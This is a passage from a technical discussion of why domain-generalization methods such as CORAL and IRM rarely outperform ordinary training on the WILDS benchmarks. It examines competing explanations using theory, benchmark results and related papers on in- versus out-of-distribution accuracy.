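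When all four training domains in their digit experiment contained the same digit images and differed only in the corner mark, CORAL raised the OOD score from ERM's 0.22 to 0.73. The score is the area under the ROC curve, for which guessing gives 0.5. In a version closer to real domains, each domain had its own digits, matched as closely as possible, and suppressing the mark tended to damage digit recognition as well. V-REx, which penalizes differences in loss between domains, reached 0.55 in that version, compared with 0.74 when the images were shared. That version also had only a quarter as many images per domain, so the experiment does not separate the effect of different digits from the effect of fewer images.

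Different hospitals and cameras never photograph the same objects, so WILDS resembles the harder version. MBDG's success on Camelyon17 fits this account, since MBDG compares two renderings of one patch. The evidence from RxRx1 counts against the account. RxRx1 has 33 training batches with more than a thousand images each, yet IRM did worse there, relative to ERM, than on any other dataset. A shortage of data in each domain does not explain this result, though small training steps still might.

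### A test-time change that the training domains do not show

An invariance penalty can only discourage differences that occur among the training domains. Suppose three training hospitals differ in how pink their slides are but all use equally sharp scanners. CORAL can make the network rely less on pinkness, which may lead it to rely more on fine texture. If a new hospital has a blurrier scanner, the network may do worse there than one that used both features.

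Rosenfeld and colleagues proved a general version of this for nonlinear models. In their setting, there is a predictor that almost minimizes the penalized IRM objective and behaves almost exactly like the best invariant predictor on the training data. In a new domain whose environmental mean lies far enough from all the training means, it makes the same prediction as ERM on nearly every example. If the correlation between environmental features and label is reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. The theorem shows only that such a predictor exists. Training may not find it, but neither the training loss nor the penalty discourages it.

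Camelyon17 fits this explanation well. CORAL and IRM scored slightly above ERM at the validation hospital but far below it at the test hospital, which is the visual outlier. This could be a coincidence, since there is only one validation hospital and one test hospital. FMoW may also fit, because all its test images are more recent than its training images.

The WILDS team assigned cameras and reviewers to training and test sets at random, and there are hundreds of training domains, so most changes that a new camera or reviewer brings should already have occurred in training. CORAL and IRM still gave no clear improvement on either the camera or the reviewer dataset.

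Unlabelled test data allow a more direct check, because an alignment method can use them to compare the training domains with the test domain itself. If the main obstacle to alignment on FMoW had been a change unseen in training, access to unlabelled images from the test years should have helped, but CORAL still did not beat ERM with the same augmentation. The same check is less informative on Camelyon17 because of the label shift in its unlabelled patches.

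### Relations between input and label that differ by domain

Invariance methods look for one rule that works everywhere, and there may not be one. Jiang and colleagues give this as the reason for LADDER, which combines separate classifiers from similar training domains. In their theoretical comparison, each domain has a position $c$, and the correct weights on the content features are

$$\beta_{\text{base}}+c\,\beta_{\text{shift}} .$$

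They proved that no single linear model can match this rule in all domains, even if it also receives style features. Such a model can adjust its prediction by an amount that depends on style, but it can't vary a content feature's weight with style.

For example, suppose four training domains have $c$ equal to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a new domain has $c=0.75$. A fixed rule that uses the average, 0.5, is off by 0.25. Averaging the two nearest domains gives 0.7, which is off by 0.05. With squared error, the extra loss is 25 times smaller. This advantage depends on domains that look alike also having similar rules.

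The mixed-to-test results seem to contradict the explanation that the same picture needs different labels in different domains. If it did, a single ordinary network could not have done well on both old and new domains, as it did once it had labels from both. On RxRx1, for example, Koh and colleagues moved half of the test images into training while keeping the training set the same size, and accuracy rose from 29.9% to 39.8%.

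But a network may recognize the domain from the image and apply a different rule in each domain, as with the villages in PovertyMap. The mixed-to-test results therefore rule out a conflict that no single model could resolve, but the correct rule could still depend on visible surroundings. Adding coordinates improved results on PovertyMap, which suggests that the correct rule there depends on location.

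WILDS also excluded at least one task whose domains follow conflicting rules. Koh and colleagues considered predicting where proteins bind to DNA in different types of cell, where the same DNA sequence can have different correct labels. They left the task out partly because they could not train one model that worked for all the cell types, even with examples from each.

The evidence on FMoW is mixed. Jiang and colleagues report that a classifier trained on one year tends to transfer less well to years whose images look less like its training images. But choosing years by style added little to LADDER's score, so differences between the years' rules probably explain little of the error.

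Amazon fits this explanation if reviewers have rating habits that can't be inferred from the text of their reviews. The small gain from training on the test reviewers' own ratings is consistent with such habits.

### Tests that do not punish shortcuts

A shortcut can become less reliable in a new domain and still predict the label better than a stable feature does. Suppose the shortcut agrees with the label 85% of the time in training, while the stable feature agrees 75% of the time everywhere. If the shortcut's agreement drops to 78% at a new camera, a model that follows it loses seven points of accuracy but is still three points more accurate than a model that follows the stable feature. Ignoring the shortcut improves accuracy only when its agreement falls below 75%. The WILDS datasets were chosen for their performance drops, but a drop alone doesn't show that the shortcut has become less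 reliable than the stable feature.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) reports a pattern that fits this explanation. It plots each model's in-distribution performance against its out-of-distribution performance, with both axes rescaled. On several datasets, including iWildCam and FMoW, the models lay close to a straight rising line, whatever their architecture, training time or amount of training data. If shortcuts had failed badly on the out-of-distribution tests, models that relied on them more should have scored higher in-distribution and lower out-of-distribution, which would have moved them away from the line.

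In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the popular benchmarks they examined are unsuitable for judging methods that remove shortcuts. They derived conditions under which a shift can reliably reveal whether a model depends on shortcuts. Under those conditions, ID and OOD accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation, but on most of the benchmarks they do. A tie with ERM on such a benchmark would be weak evidence of whether a method had achieved invariance.

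However, the straight line depends on which models the researchers plotted. If nearly all of them came from ordinary training, they may share the same shortcuts, and a model without those shortcuts might lie well above the line. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained models to differ from one another and found cases, including on Camelyon17, where higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. They argued that earlier studies could have missed such cases because of the models they chose, and that selecting models by ID accuracy would discard those with the best OOD accuracy.

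The WILDS baselines contain a hint of the same thing, since Camelyon17 models that performed almost identically at the training hospitals differed widely at the test hospital. When Koh and colleagues selected models on ID data, the standard deviation in accuracy between runs was 0.1 points at the training hospitals but 4.9 at the test hospital. Selecting on the validation hospital instead lowered ID accuracy but raised test accuracy. Miller and colleagues also found a weaker correlation between ID and OOD accuracy on this dataset, so the argument that the test is misspecified has less force here.

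On iWildCam, the linear trend between in-distribution and OOD performance coexists with a shortcut that does some harm. Pasting animals onto random backgrounds moved models above the line and raised their OOD scores, so at least some independence from the background helps on the test. CORAL and IRM did not achieve this gain using camera labels. The explanation seems more plausible for FMoW, where models follow the line and nobody has identified a particular visual shortcut whose removal raises the score.

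The claim that ERM was close to the best possible result holds up only on Amazon. On the other four datasets, other methods scored much higher without labels from the test domains, using stain augmentation, pasted backgrounds, coordinates or better pretrained features. Most of these gains relied on information that the 2021 baselines did not have, so they show that higher scores were possible, but not that a method could have reached them using the domain labels alone.
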